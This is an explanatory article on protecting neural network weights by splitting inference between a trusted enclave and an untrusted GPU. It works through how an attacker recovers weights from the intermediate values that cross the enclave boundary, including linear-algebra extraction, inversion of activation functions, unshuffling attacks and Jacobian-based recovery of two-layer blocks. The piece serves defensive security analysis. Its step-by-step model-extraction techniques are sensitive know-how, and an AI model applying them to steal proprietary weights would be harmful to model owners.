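# Shielding Activation Functions Together with Adjacent Linear Layers in Enclave-Partitioned Neural Networks

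## Enclaves, untrusted accelerators and what an attacker sees

Enclave-partitioned inference runs a trained neural network on a machine that somebody else controls without giving that person the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Part of the network runs inside an enclave, an area of the hardware whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read. The rest runs on an accelerator, a graphics processor (GPU) or neural processing unit (NPU) that does heavy arithmetic quickly but whose data the machine's owner can read. Designs differ mainly in which layers they place in the enclave.

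*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, gives latency, bandwidth, privacy and regulation as reasons for owners to put their networks on such machines. Rules in healthcare and finance, for example, often stop sensitive data from being sent to an outside server, so the model has to run where the data is. But whoever holds the phone or the car then also holds the model. Owners who run their models in the cloud face the same exposure. In ordinary cloud computing, according to Intel, the operator's software can read the whole memory of a customer's virtual machine, including proprietary algorithms.

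A trained model is worth stealing because it is expensive to make. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cite a 340-million-parameter model that needed $61,000 of hardware for a single training run, and add that searching for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final run. An attacker can also use a stolen copy to find inputs that fool the original, or to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

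### Enclaves in current hardware

Most papers call an enclave a trusted execution environment (TEE), and manufacturers build them in several ways. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a single application set aside a private region of memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, only threads running inside the region can read it, and the processor encrypts the contents before they leave its caches. Arm TrustZone, which many phones carry, divides the processor into a secure side and an ordinary side that runs the operating system and apps. The secure side stays isolated even if the operating system is hostile. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, from the host and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. SGX and TDX also support attestation, in which the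 hardware signs a statement about the code it has loaded and a remote model owner can check the signature before sending any weights.

SGX hardware stops other devices from reading enclave memory directly, so the enclave has to copy any data the GPU will process into ordinary memory, where the operating system can also read it. A transfer in either direction over the boundary between the enclave and the outside is called a crossing, and the attacker sees all the data transferred.

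An owner could avoid the problem by running the whole network in the enclave, but this makes inference up to fifty times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Some newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation, extend the protection to the accelerator, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) says they are beginning to make whole-model protection workable for large models. Most accelerators lack this feature, and the partitioned designs assume an ordinary, untrusted one.

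### Where the secrets are and where the work is

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most layers have the same two-step form. If x is the vector of numbers that enters the layer, then

z = Wx + b

h = φ(z)

The linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b to produce z. The activation function φ then applies a fixed nonlinear operation to z, and its output h becomes the input x of the next layer. ReLU, the usual choice in image networks, replaces every negative number with zero. GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to one. We call x, z and h the intermediate values.

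Training changes W and b but not φ, so all the secrets are in the linear layers. An attacker who knows that a network uses ReLU has nothing more to learn about that step. Convolutions, the main linear layers of image networks, follow the same formula. A convolution multiplies each small, overlapping patch of its input by the same matrix, so it has few weights for the amount of arithmetic it does.

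The linear layers also account for nearly all the computation. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications, while the ReLU that follows makes 4,096 comparisons. In a 3×3 convolution with 512 input channels, each output value takes 4,608 multiplications, and the ReLU then makes one comparison. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that the nonlinear layers make up about 1.5% of the computation for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on one CPU thread. VGG16's layers are unusually computation-heavy, however. MobileNet, an image network for small devices, does far less arithmetic per layer, so outsourcing its linear layers saves less.

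Transformers, the networks behind language models, need one more category. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, sort a transformer's operations by whether they hold proprietary weights and whether they account for most of the computation. The linear layers do both. Attention, the step in which each word's representation draws on those of other words, also multiplies intermediate values together. These products contain no weights, but the computation they require grows with the square of the text's length, so recent systems send them to the accelerator too. Normalization, softmax and the other activation functions need little enough computation to run in the enclave.

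### Slalom and the activation-only split

Given these proportions, an obvious way to divide the work is the activation-only split, which keeps the activation functions in the enclave and sends every linear layer to the accelerator. In a network like VGG16, the enclave then does a percent or two of the arithmetic.

The split goes back to Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh presented at the ICLR conference in 2019. Slalom was designed for a client that sends private data to a server containing both an SGX enclave and a GPU, and trusts only the enclave. It aims to stop the server from learning the input or passing off a wrong answer as the network's output, rather than to prevent weight theft. For each linear layer, the enclave hides x by adding fresh random numbers (a one-time pad), lets the GPU multiply, removes the effect of the pad and runs a quick randomized check of the product. The enclave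 then applies φ itself, because the pad and the check both depend on the operation being linear. With both protections on, Slalom's measured throughput was 4 to 11 times that of running everything in the enclave.

For one image, VGG16's linear layers take in 9.1 million numbers and output 13.6 million, all of which cross the enclave boundary. In Slalom, the pad makes these numbers useless to an eavesdropper.

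Slalom does not hide the weights from the server, which receives the model as one of its inputs. Tramèr and Boneh define privacy of the model against a malicious server and note that Slalom does not provide it. This is not a defect for the uses they describe, since the model is either public or the server's own property. In the proprietary case, the model must be hidden from the client, who receives only the answer.

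Slalom's one-time pad covers the input x, but the weights W sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The related-work section of *Amulet* (2025) can obscure this, because it mentions the pad and puts Slalom first in a line of designs that keep nonlinear layers in the enclave "while obfuscating the others". Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, left Slalom out of their security tests as one of three designs that cannot defend against model stealing at all.

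Later designs used Slalom's split to protect weights. ShadowNet, for example, applies a secret linear transformation to each convolution's weights before sending them to the GPU, and keeps the ReLU layers in the enclave. Some disguise is necessary because the GPU cannot compute Wx without some form of W. If the GPU receives W in the clear, the enclave protects only activation functions, which are already public. An activation-only split is therefore at most as secure as its disguised weights, meaning weights transformed in a way that the enclave can undo with little computation. The alternative is to move linear layers back into the enclave, either one at a time or as a shielded block, a run of consecutive layers whose intermediate values are not visible outside the enclave.

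### The attacker

The attacker in this literature is usually the legitimate owner of the device or the operator of the server, with full control over everything outside the enclave. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), for example, treats the GPU and its memory as open to the device owner. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker record every array that crosses the boundary and everything the accelerator derives from it. Many designs change the disguise every few rounds to keep observations from accumulating, but this kind of attacker can keep each version and compare them.

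An attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as their access. Model owners commonly fine-tune a public network, meaning they continue its training on their own private data. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify the public network with standard fingerprinting techniques, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can also infer the secret network's architecture. The attacker then has a full set of weights that resemble the secret ones before looking at the accelerator. Earlier designers often tested their schemes against an attacker without this knowledge, which is one reason their results looked better than later ones.

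The attacker can also query the system as any customer would. Both groups cap the number of queries at less than 1% of the size of the training set, which means fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the system returns only a label, without confidence scores. They checked 24 popular Android apps covering eight tasks, and all of them returned only labels. The query cap is a weaker assumption. Zhang and colleagues say query-based theft usually takes tens of thousands of queries, and someone who owns the phone has plenty of time to make them. The cap therefore holds only where something in the enclave limits the query rate or where labelled inputs are hard to get.

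A passive attacker, the kind Zhou and colleagues assume, follows the protocol and only watches. An active attacker, such as the malicious server in Slalom's security definitions, can also change what the accelerator returns. This can expose weights as well as cause wrong answers, so a design that withstands a passive attacker may still fail against an active one. Unless the enclave checks the result first, an attacker who returns a false z chooses the numbers the enclave computes on next and can see the effect at the following crossing.

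Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both leave out side channels, which are leaks through timing, power consumption or the processor's internal behaviour. Tramèr and Boneh argue that one large class of these matters little here, since a neural network performs the same operations whatever its input. They concede that attacks on speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions ahead of time, have damaged SGX's security. On simpler hardware, Batina and others recovered a network's function from a microprocessor's power draw, in work cited by Jagielski and colleagues. Security claims about a split network therefore concern what crosses the enclave boundary and assume that the enclave itself is secure.

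### What counts as stealing the weights

The most demanding goal is to recover the exact weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a ReLU network from its inputs and outputs alone, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Take two successive linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and let P be a matrix that reorders neurons. Since ReLU acts on each number separately,

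W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂Pᵀ) φ(PW₁x + Pb₁)

for every x, and the two sides have different weights. Scaling has the same effect: multiply the weights and bias that feed one ReLU neuron by any c > 0, divide the weights that leave it by c, and the output does not change.

Functionally equivalent weights differ from the originals in such ways but give the same output for every possible input, so they are as useful to a thief as the originals. They can be extremely hard to recover from queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can have (256 for an 8-bit pixel). Such a network can output zero on all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of its inputs, and the attacker has to find that fraction. This is a worst case, and the proof requires that the attacker see only the network's inputs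 and outputs. Jagielski and colleagues observe that extraction becomes practical without that restriction. A partitioned network removes the restriction by design wherever intermediate values cross the enclave boundary in the clear.

Most attackers would settle for a surrogate model, a copy built from whatever the system exposes that does the job about as well. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call it a substitute model in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. Two common measures of its quality are accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, and fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the original, including the original's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues define an attack as successful when the surrogate's accuracy is within a chosen margin δ of the original's. By that standard, a scheme can fail even if it hides many weights perfectly, because further training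 on a few hundred labelled examples may make up for the missing weights.

Zhang and colleagues give two baselines for judging a surrogate's accuracy. In the no-shield baseline, the whole network runs on the accelerator and the attacker copies it. In the whole-model baseline, the whole network runs in the enclave and outputs only labels, so the attacker must start from the public model and train it on the labels obtained from queries. For ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the surrogate reached 81.63% accuracy without a shield and 15.41% with the whole network in the enclave. Averaged over three networks and four datasets, the accuracy without a shield was about 4.3 times the accuracy with the whole network in the enclave.

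A split can at best match the whole-model baseline, in which the attacker sees only labels, and that baseline is well above zero. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the same attacker still reached 45.41% with ResNet18, compared with 90.78% without a shield. A split can therefore only prevent the accelerator from adding to what the attacker learns from the labels.

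## What visible inputs and outputs reveal about one shielded layer

Intermediate values that cross the enclave boundary in plaintext can reveal the weights of a layer that never leaves the enclave. How much they reveal depends on the operations between one visible vector and the next. If those operations include at most one linear layer, an attacker can usually recover its weights, or functionally equivalent ones, with linear algebra.

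If the enclave holds only the activation functions and the weights are left in plain form, the attacker can read the weights in the GPU's memory. Moving a neighbouring linear layer into the enclave keeps that layer's weights off the GPU, but the GPU still computes the layer's inputs and uses its outputs, and the attacker can record both.

### A linear layer between two visible vectors

Suppose the enclave holds one linear layer with d inputs and nothing else. For each input x the attacker sees z = Wx + b. If wᵢ is the i-th row of W, the i-th output is

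zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

The attacker knows zᵢ and x, which leaves d + 1 unknowns: d weights and one bias. A second input gives a second equation in the same unknowns, and d + 1 inputs give as many equations as unknowns. The system has one solution if the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no input vector, with a 1 appended to stand for the bias, is a weighted sum of the others. The same inputs serve every row of W, so the number of outputs makes no difference. In matrix form, if the columns of X are the inputs with a 1 appended and the columns of Z are the matching outputs,

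[W b] = Z X⁻¹

The solution is exactly W. Reordering or rescaling neurons can leave a whole network's output unchanged, but here it would change z, which the attacker sees.

Zhao and colleagues class this as an equation-solving attack, in which the attacker finds the parameters by solving a set of equations. For linear regression, which is a linear layer with a single output, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) also finds that d + 1 queries recover the model exactly and with certainty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, apply the argument to enclaves. In their example, the enclave shields a convolution but leaves its input and output unprotected, so an attacker on the GPU can collect input-output pairs and solve for the weights.

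The nearest experiment is on language models served over the internet. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on models in which a public encoder feeds a single private classification layer. Anyone can run the public encoder to compute the private layer's inputs, so the attacker is in almost the same position as someone watching an enclave. The attacks extracted the layer with high fidelity from a small number of ordinary-looking queries. If the owner had also fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker no longer knew the inputs exactly, and the best method combined algebra with training. An attacker watching an enclave that receives x in the clear doesn't have this difficulty, because they can read x however much private training went into the earlier layers.

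Placing the activation function before the linear layer changes little. The enclave now takes in z and returns Wφ(z) + b. Since φ is public, the attacker can compute φ(z) and again knows both the input and output of the linear layer. The vectors φ(z), rather than the vectors z, now have to be independent. If an entry of φ(z) is zero for every input the attacker tries, as can happen with ReLU, the corresponding column of W stays unknown, but it has no effect on the output for those inputs.

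### A linear layer followed by ReLU

If the enclave applies ReLU after the linear layer, the attacker sees max(0, zᵢ) in place of zᵢ. A positive output equals zᵢ, so it gives the same equation as before. A zero gives only an inequality, wᵢ · x + bᵢ ≤ 0. The attacker therefore needs d + 1 independent inputs for which the neuron's output is positive, and can discard the rest.

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs, no bias and

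W = [[2, −1], [1, 3]]

and suppose that the attacker observes the outputs for three inputs.

| Input x | Wx (inside the enclave) | Visible output | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | w₁₁ = 2 and w₂₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | w₁₂ ≤ 0 and w₂₂ = 3 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | w₁₁ + w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ + w₂₂ = 4 |

After two inputs, the attacker knows three of the four weights. The attacker knows only that the fourth, w₁₂, is zero or negative, because ReLU has turned its value of −1 into a zero. The third input makes the first neuron's sum positive, so the attacker can solve 2 + w₁₂ = 1 to get w₁₂ = −1. The second row's equation is not needed to find the weights, but the attacker can use it to check them.

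The attacker needs extra inputs, about twice as many if a neuron's output is positive for about half of them. A neuron that is rarely positive requires even more, and one that is never positive for the attacker's inputs stays unknown. The attacker's surrogate model can output zero for such a neuron and still match the original on every input tried so far.

Like ReLU, GELU is positive only when its input is positive. It always increases in that range, so the attacker can convert each positive output back into a single value of zᵢ. Below zero, the curve dips to about −0.17 and rises again, so a negative output usually corresponds to two possible values of zᵢ. The attacker can ignore those outputs, as with ReLU's zeros.

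Recovering one layer from its visible inputs and outputs is much easier than extracting a ReLU network from its final outputs. Without the intermediate values, an attacker has to search for the inputs at which hidden neurons switch between zero and positive. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), efficient attacks of this kind depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and handle only fairly small or simple networks. When the output of every neuron is visible, the attacker can see which ones are positive and doesn't need to search.

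### Sigmoid, softmax and LayerNorm

Other functions lose different information. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and loses nothing, because each output comes from exactly one input. The attacker inverts it and obtains a linear equation:

log(h / (1 − h)) = w · x + b

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this equation against logistic regression, a classifier made of one linear layer and a sigmoid. They trained models on a range of small datasets and extracted each from d + 1 predictions, which took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. In their setting the model sat behind a paid prediction service, but the algebra requires only the sigmoid's output, which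 the service returned.

Softmax computes its probabilities by exponentiating each entry of z and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every entry of z leaves the probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the overall level of z and keeps the differences. The attacker recovers them by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two outputs, which cancels the total:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

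When a shielded linear layer is followed by softmax and the attacker sees the probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio of any two probabilities is linear in the layer's input, plus a bias. If the input has d dimensions, d + 1 independent inputs suffice to recover the differences between the rows of weights and between their biases. The attacker can set one row and its bias to zero and express the others relative to it. The resulting weights differ from the originals but produce the same probabilities for every input.

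Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights less directly, by numerical optimization. For a softmax classifier with 530 unknowns, 265 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, and 530 queries gave complete agreement. This result matters only if the probabilities leave the enclave. The systems that Zhang and colleagues checked return only labels, so the final softmax would give an attacker much less information.

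LayerNorm is a step that transformers use to keep intermediate values in a stable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. Leave the learned numbers aside at first. If the enclave computes z = Wx + b and releases only the normalized vector u, the attacker loses two numbers per input: the mean and the standard deviation of z. Call the standard deviation s, and write W̄ and b̄ for W and b after subtracting the mean of each column. Then

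W̄x + b̄ − s u = 0

The attacker knows x and u, and the equation is linear in the unknowns. With k outputs, each input adds one new unknown, s, and k − 1 independent equations. If the layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, 771 inputs supply enough equations, two more than without LayerNorm. The solution determines W̄ and b̄ up to a common positive factor. LayerNorm cancels that factor, so the recovered weights are functionally equivalent to the originals.

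The learned numbers add 1,536 unknowns at this width and make the equations nonlinear, so the attacker would have to fit them numerically. This argument rests on counting equations rather than on an experiment, and practical difficulties are most likely to arise with LayerNorm.

### Batch normalization, skip connections and pooling

Image networks often place batch normalization after a convolution. During training this step depends on the other images in the batch, but in a finished network it multiplies each channel by a fixed number aᵢ and adds another, cᵢ. The enclave's output is then

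aᵢ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) + cᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ) · x + (aᵢbᵢ + cᵢ)

which is another linear layer with different weights. The attacker solves for the combined weights and never needs to separate them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues make the same point about services that rescale a customer's data before passing it to the model: the attacker can treat the scaling as part of the learned weights.

A skip connection adds an earlier vector to a layer's output, as in ResNet and transformers. If that vector crossed the boundary in the clear, the attacker can subtract it and solve for W and b as before. If the skipped vector is the layer's own input x, the output is Wx + b + x = (W + I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix, so the attacker can solve for W + I and subtract I. A skip connection helps the owner only if it carries a vector the attacker has not seen, which means the enclave is hiding more than this one layer.

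Max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small area of an image, hides the weights better. If the enclave applies it after the convolution, each visible output still equals wᵢ · x + bᵢ for one of the pooled patches, but the attacker doesn't know which. Until the attacker identifies the patch, the equations aren't linear and can't be solved directly for the weights. An attacker could still guess the patches, solve for the weights, and use the result to improve the guesses, but this isn't guaranteed to converge to the right weights.

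### How many queries a real layer takes

A fully connected layer in a transformer processes each token, a word or piece of a word, separately. A layer with 768 inputs has 769 unknowns per output, and each token gives one equation per output. If the layer has 768 outputs, a single text with 769 independent token vectors could therefore be enough in principle to solve for all 590,592 unknowns.

Convolutions help the attacker further because they reuse the same weights across the image. A 3×3 filter over 64 input channels has 3 × 3 × 64 weights and a bias, or 577 unknowns. If its output is a 32×32 map, one image gives 1,024 equations. The table extends these counts to two larger layers like those in VGG16. The last column assumes that the enclave also applies ReLU and that half of each neuron's outputs are zero.

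| Layer inside the enclave | Unknowns per output neuron or filter | Equations per query | Queries needed, linear layer alone | Queries needed with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 768 inputs, applied to each token | 769 | 1 per token | 769 tokens | about 1,538 tokens |
| 3×3 convolution, 64 input channels, 32×32 output | 577 | 1,024 | 1 image | 2 images |
| 3×3 convolution, 512 input channels, 14×14 output | 4,609 | 196 | 24 images | 48 images |
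| Fully connected, 4,096 inputs, one vector per image | 4,097 | 1 | 4,097 images | about 8,194 images |

Most of these minimums are small compared with what an attacker can collect on their own device. The exceptions are fully connected layers in image networks and deep convolutions on small images. On 32×32 images such as those in CIFAR-10, VGG16's last convolutions produce maps of only 2×2, and the attacker needs 1,153 images even without ReLU. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker is limited to fewer than 500 queries, which would give too few equations to determine these layers' weights. The true weights would be one of many solutions, and an attacker who has the public network could choose the solution closest to that network's weights.

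An active attacker can also alter the vectors that enter the enclave, and *TEESlice* describes one who does so in small steps to infer what is inside. For a bare linear layer, changing one entry of x changes the output by the corresponding column of W, multiplied by the size of the change. Inputs chosen this way are guaranteed to be independent, whereas those from ordinary images and texts may not be. The minimum number of vectors needed to recover W stays the same, so limiting how often the enclave runs would still have some effect.

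### Independent inputs and rounding

The counts above assume that every new input adds new information, but real intermediate values sometimes don't meet this assumption. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) examined the final vectors of GPT-2 Small, a language model of width 768, over 10,000 queries. At the model's default 16-bit precision, the vectors varied in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the others.

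If a layer's inputs never vary in some direction, its outputs do not depend on the weights in that direction, so the attacker cannot determine those weights. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives an extreme example, a toy network whose 64-number vectors vary in only 8 directions. Changing 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one of its weight matrices had no effect on the output beyond 64-bit rounding error.

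The attacker doesn't recover the original weights but still gets a copy that behaves identically on inputs like those already seen, which is what most thieves want. The copy could behave differently on unusual inputs, or after further training that moves the layer's input vectors in new directions.

Rounding also causes errors in the recovered weights, and these are worst when the inputs are nearly identical. Suppose the attacker has inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), and the enclave rounds its outputs to three decimal places. The second weight is the difference between the outputs divided by 0.001. Each output can be wrong by 0.0005, so the estimate of that weight can be wrong by as much as 1. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the condition number, the ratio of the input matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Attackers can reduce the error by choosing more varied inputs, or by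 collecting more equations than unknowns and finding the weights that fit them best.

Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic doesn't prevent recovery of the weights. Carlini and colleagues studied the last layer of language models, which turns a hidden vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. They saw only the scores, so they could recover the matrix only up to an unknown linear map. An attacker who also sees the hidden vectors has an easier task. After fitting the best such map, the typical error for four 16-bit models, including LLaMA 65B, was between 3×10⁻⁵ and 8×10⁻⁵, compared with about 2×10⁻² for randomly guessed weights.

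Adding noise to the outputs, or rounding them more coarsely, gradually degrades the recovered weights. In Khilar's toy model, the error stayed at roughly 3% of the size of the noise as the noise grew. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested rounding on softmax classifiers, reporting probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the extraction. Rounding to two or three places made the extracted copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

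An owner could round more coarsely, but the next layer on the GPU has to use the same rounded numbers, so too much rounding would hurt the network's accuracy. Storing weights as 8-bit integers makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because an estimate of a weight only has to be close enough to round to the right integer.

### Shuffled intermediate values

If visible vectors reveal the weights, one defence is to shuffle their entries. ReLU and GELU act on each entry separately, so whoever computes them doesn't need to know which neuron an entry belongs to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, using cryptographic inference rather than an enclave. In this setting, a client with a private input and a server with a private model compute the linear layers together, under encryption or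 on data split into random shares.

Nonlinear layers take up 75–90% of the running time in such protocols, so some designs reveal the intermediate values to the client, who computes the nonlinear layers in the clear. This makes inference tens of times faster. The client then sees the input and output of every linear layer, as in the simplest enclave case, but the server shuffles each vector into a new random order for every query. Supporters of this defence argued that guessing the order is hopeless, because even 100 numbers have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible arrangements.

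If two vectors contain almost the same values in different orders, the attacker can match their numbers without guessing, because each number in the first will be much closer to its counterpart in the second than to any other number. Finding the matching with the smallest total squared difference is a standard assignment problem with an efficient exact solution. The attacker picks one vector as a reference and reorders all the others to match it. The reference's order remains unknown, but all the vectors now share it.

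A client can't easily get a language model to produce nearly identical vectors, because the inputs are words and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Li, Wang and colleagues instead used the small random errors that the cryptographic protocols introduce. These protocols represent numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and cut off the excess after each multiplication, which causes a random error in the last digit. At the default precision of 18 bits, the error is about 2⁻¹⁸. Sending the same prompt many times gives the client many slightly different copies of each vector.

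Once the vectors are in a common order, the attacker solves the linear system as usual. If P and Q are the matrices that shuffle a layer's inputs and outputs, the attacker recovers QWPᵀ, which is functionally equivalent to W as long as consecutive layers use the same order.

The attack needs vectors that are close enough to match, but such vectors are nearly identical, which makes the linear system badly conditioned. The researchers dealt with this by collecting 16 times as many queries as the model's largest layer dimension and ignoring directions more than 10⁷ times weaker than the strongest. This came to 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimated the cost at under a dollar per model at commercial prices, since each query needs only a very short answer.

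At 18-bit precision, the matching step misplaced at most four numbers per vector on average, in vectors of 512 to 3,072 numbers. At 14 bits it misplaced more, up to 52 in a vector of 2,048. The recovered weights mostly differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in L1 norm. Lower precision sometimes gave more accurate weights despite the worse matching, because the larger random errors made the vectors more varied.

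These errors were small for individual weights but made the whole model perform worse. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.11 and the stolen copy 47.92, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy reached 21.15. Pythia-70m scored 31.81, its stolen copy 44.46, and the copy after training 32.43. An attacker who can do a little training on ordinary text therefore ends up with nearly the original model.

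Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers expect recovery to get worse as models grow. Recovery was also less successful when the protocol hid the matrix products inside attention. Attention uses four weight matrices, one each for queries, keys, values and output, and with the products hidden, the attacker can only solve for combinations of them. The researchers recovered the combination of value and output weights, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. They did not recover the combination of query and key weights, where the number of unknowns grows with the square of the model's width, reaching 768² for one attention head in GPT-2.

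An enclave may not produce the random errors that this attack relies on, so the result doesn't transfer directly to enclaves that shuffle. An attacker would need another source of nearly identical vectors. One who controls the GPU could try slightly changing the numbers it returns, provided that the enclave doesn't detect the changes. The researchers ruled this out in the cryptographic setting by assuming that the client follows the protocol.

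They suggest two defences. The first is to add noise, which makes matching harder, but too much of it reduces the model's accuracy. The second is to compute LayerNorm privately, which hides either the input or the output of every linear layer. They say this makes weight recovery impossible, but that is too strong as a general rule, since Carlini and colleagues recovered a final layer up to a linear map without seeing its inputs. That attack needs a layer with more outputs than inputs, though, and the attacker still has to find the unknown map. In an enclave, the equivalent defence would be to keep LayerNorm inside together with the linear layers on both sides of it, so that the vectors between them never cross the boundary.

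## Shielding several layers as one block

The smallest block that keeps intermediate values out of sight has two linear layers with an activation function between them. With ReLU, it computes

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The attacker sees the input x of W₁ and the output y of W₂, but the hidden values between them stay inside the enclave. A single shielded layer is easy to solve because the attacker sees both its input and its output. In the block, each output is a sum of products whose factors are both unknown, and ReLU removes some of these products depending on x, so the attacker cannot find the weights by solving a single linear system.

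Over small regions, though, the block is still linear. Call a hidden neuron "on" if its value before ReLU is positive. As long as the same neurons stay on,

y = Jx + constant, with J = W₂DW₁

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. J is the block's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. If x has d entries, an attacker who can evaluate the block at d + 1 points in one region can solve for J, just as for a single layer. That alone does not give W₁ and W₂, because many pairs of matrices have the same product.

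### What one switching neuron reveals

If x moves far enough for one hidden neuron to switch on, one entry of D changes from 0 to 1 and the Jacobian jumps:

J(on) − J(off) = c rᵀ

Here r is the row of W₁ that feeds the neuron, and c is the column of W₂ that carries its output onward. A column times a row is a rank-one matrix, so every row of the product is a multiple of r and every column is a multiple of c. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet et al., 2026) derives the formula for ReLU networks of any depth. In deeper networks, r also includes the effect of the layers before the neuron, and c includes the effect of the layers after it.

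Take a block with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and

W₁ = [[1, 2], [1, −1]], b₁ = (−4, 0), W₂ = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]], b₂ = (0, 0)

The first hidden neuron has row (1, 2) and column (3, −1), and is on where x₁ + 2x₂ > 4. The attacker evaluates the block at three points on each side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4.

| Input x | Hidden values after ReLU (inside the enclave) | Visible output y |
|---|---|---|
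| (2, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 3) |
| (2.1, 0.5) | (0, 1.6) | (0, 3.2) |
| (2, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 2.8) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| (3.1, 1) | (1.1, 2.1) | (3.3, 3.1) |
| (3, 1.1) | (1.2, 1.9) | (3.6, 2.6) |

In the first three rows, raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output by (0, 0.2), and raising x₂ by 0.1 changes it by (0, −0.2). Dividing by 0.1 gives the two columns of the Jacobian, [[0, 0], [2, −2]]. The last three rows give [[3, 6], [1, −4]] in the same way. The difference between the two Jacobians is

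[[3, 6], [−1, −2]]

Both rows are multiples of (1, 2) and both columns are multiples of (3, −1), so the attacker has a row of W₁ and a column of W₂ without seeing any hidden values. To find the bias, the attacker locates the point where the neuron switches, which is where the two linear pieces agree. On the line from (2, 0.5) to (3, 1), they agree at (2.5, 0.75). The neuron's value before ReLU is zero there, so its bias is −(2.5 + 2 × 0.75) = −4.

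The jump does not determine the neuron's scale. For example, the row (2, 4) with bias −8 and column (1.5, −0.5) produces the same jump and the same outputs. The neurons' original order also remains unknown, because the attacker numbers them in the order it finds them. This does not protect the owner, because weights that differ only in neuron order or scale compute the same function.

The neuron's sign is also ambiguous. A neuron with the row (−1, −2), bias 4 and column (3, −1) is on where the real one is off, and it produces the same jump. Abad and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to reproduce the function has to resolve this. In a block with one hidden layer, the attacker can do so simply. Since ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t), the two versions differ only by a linear function of x. The attacker can pick either version and add a linear layer alongside the copy to make up the difference,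 solving for its weights from d + 1 points. That layer also absorbs any hidden neurons that are always on. The copy's architecture differs from the original's, but its outputs are the same.

### Recorded inputs and chosen inputs

The example assumes that the attacker can choose x. A passive attacker has only the vectors that ordinary queries send into the block. If the hidden layer is wide, two of these vectors rarely turn on exactly the same neurons, so the attacker can't collect d + 1 points from one region or compare two regions that differ in a single neuron. Very narrow layers are an exception. Eight hidden neurons have at most 256 on/off patterns, so among 201,000 recorded vectors of 784 numbers, at least 785 must share a pattern, though the attacker would still have to work out which ones.

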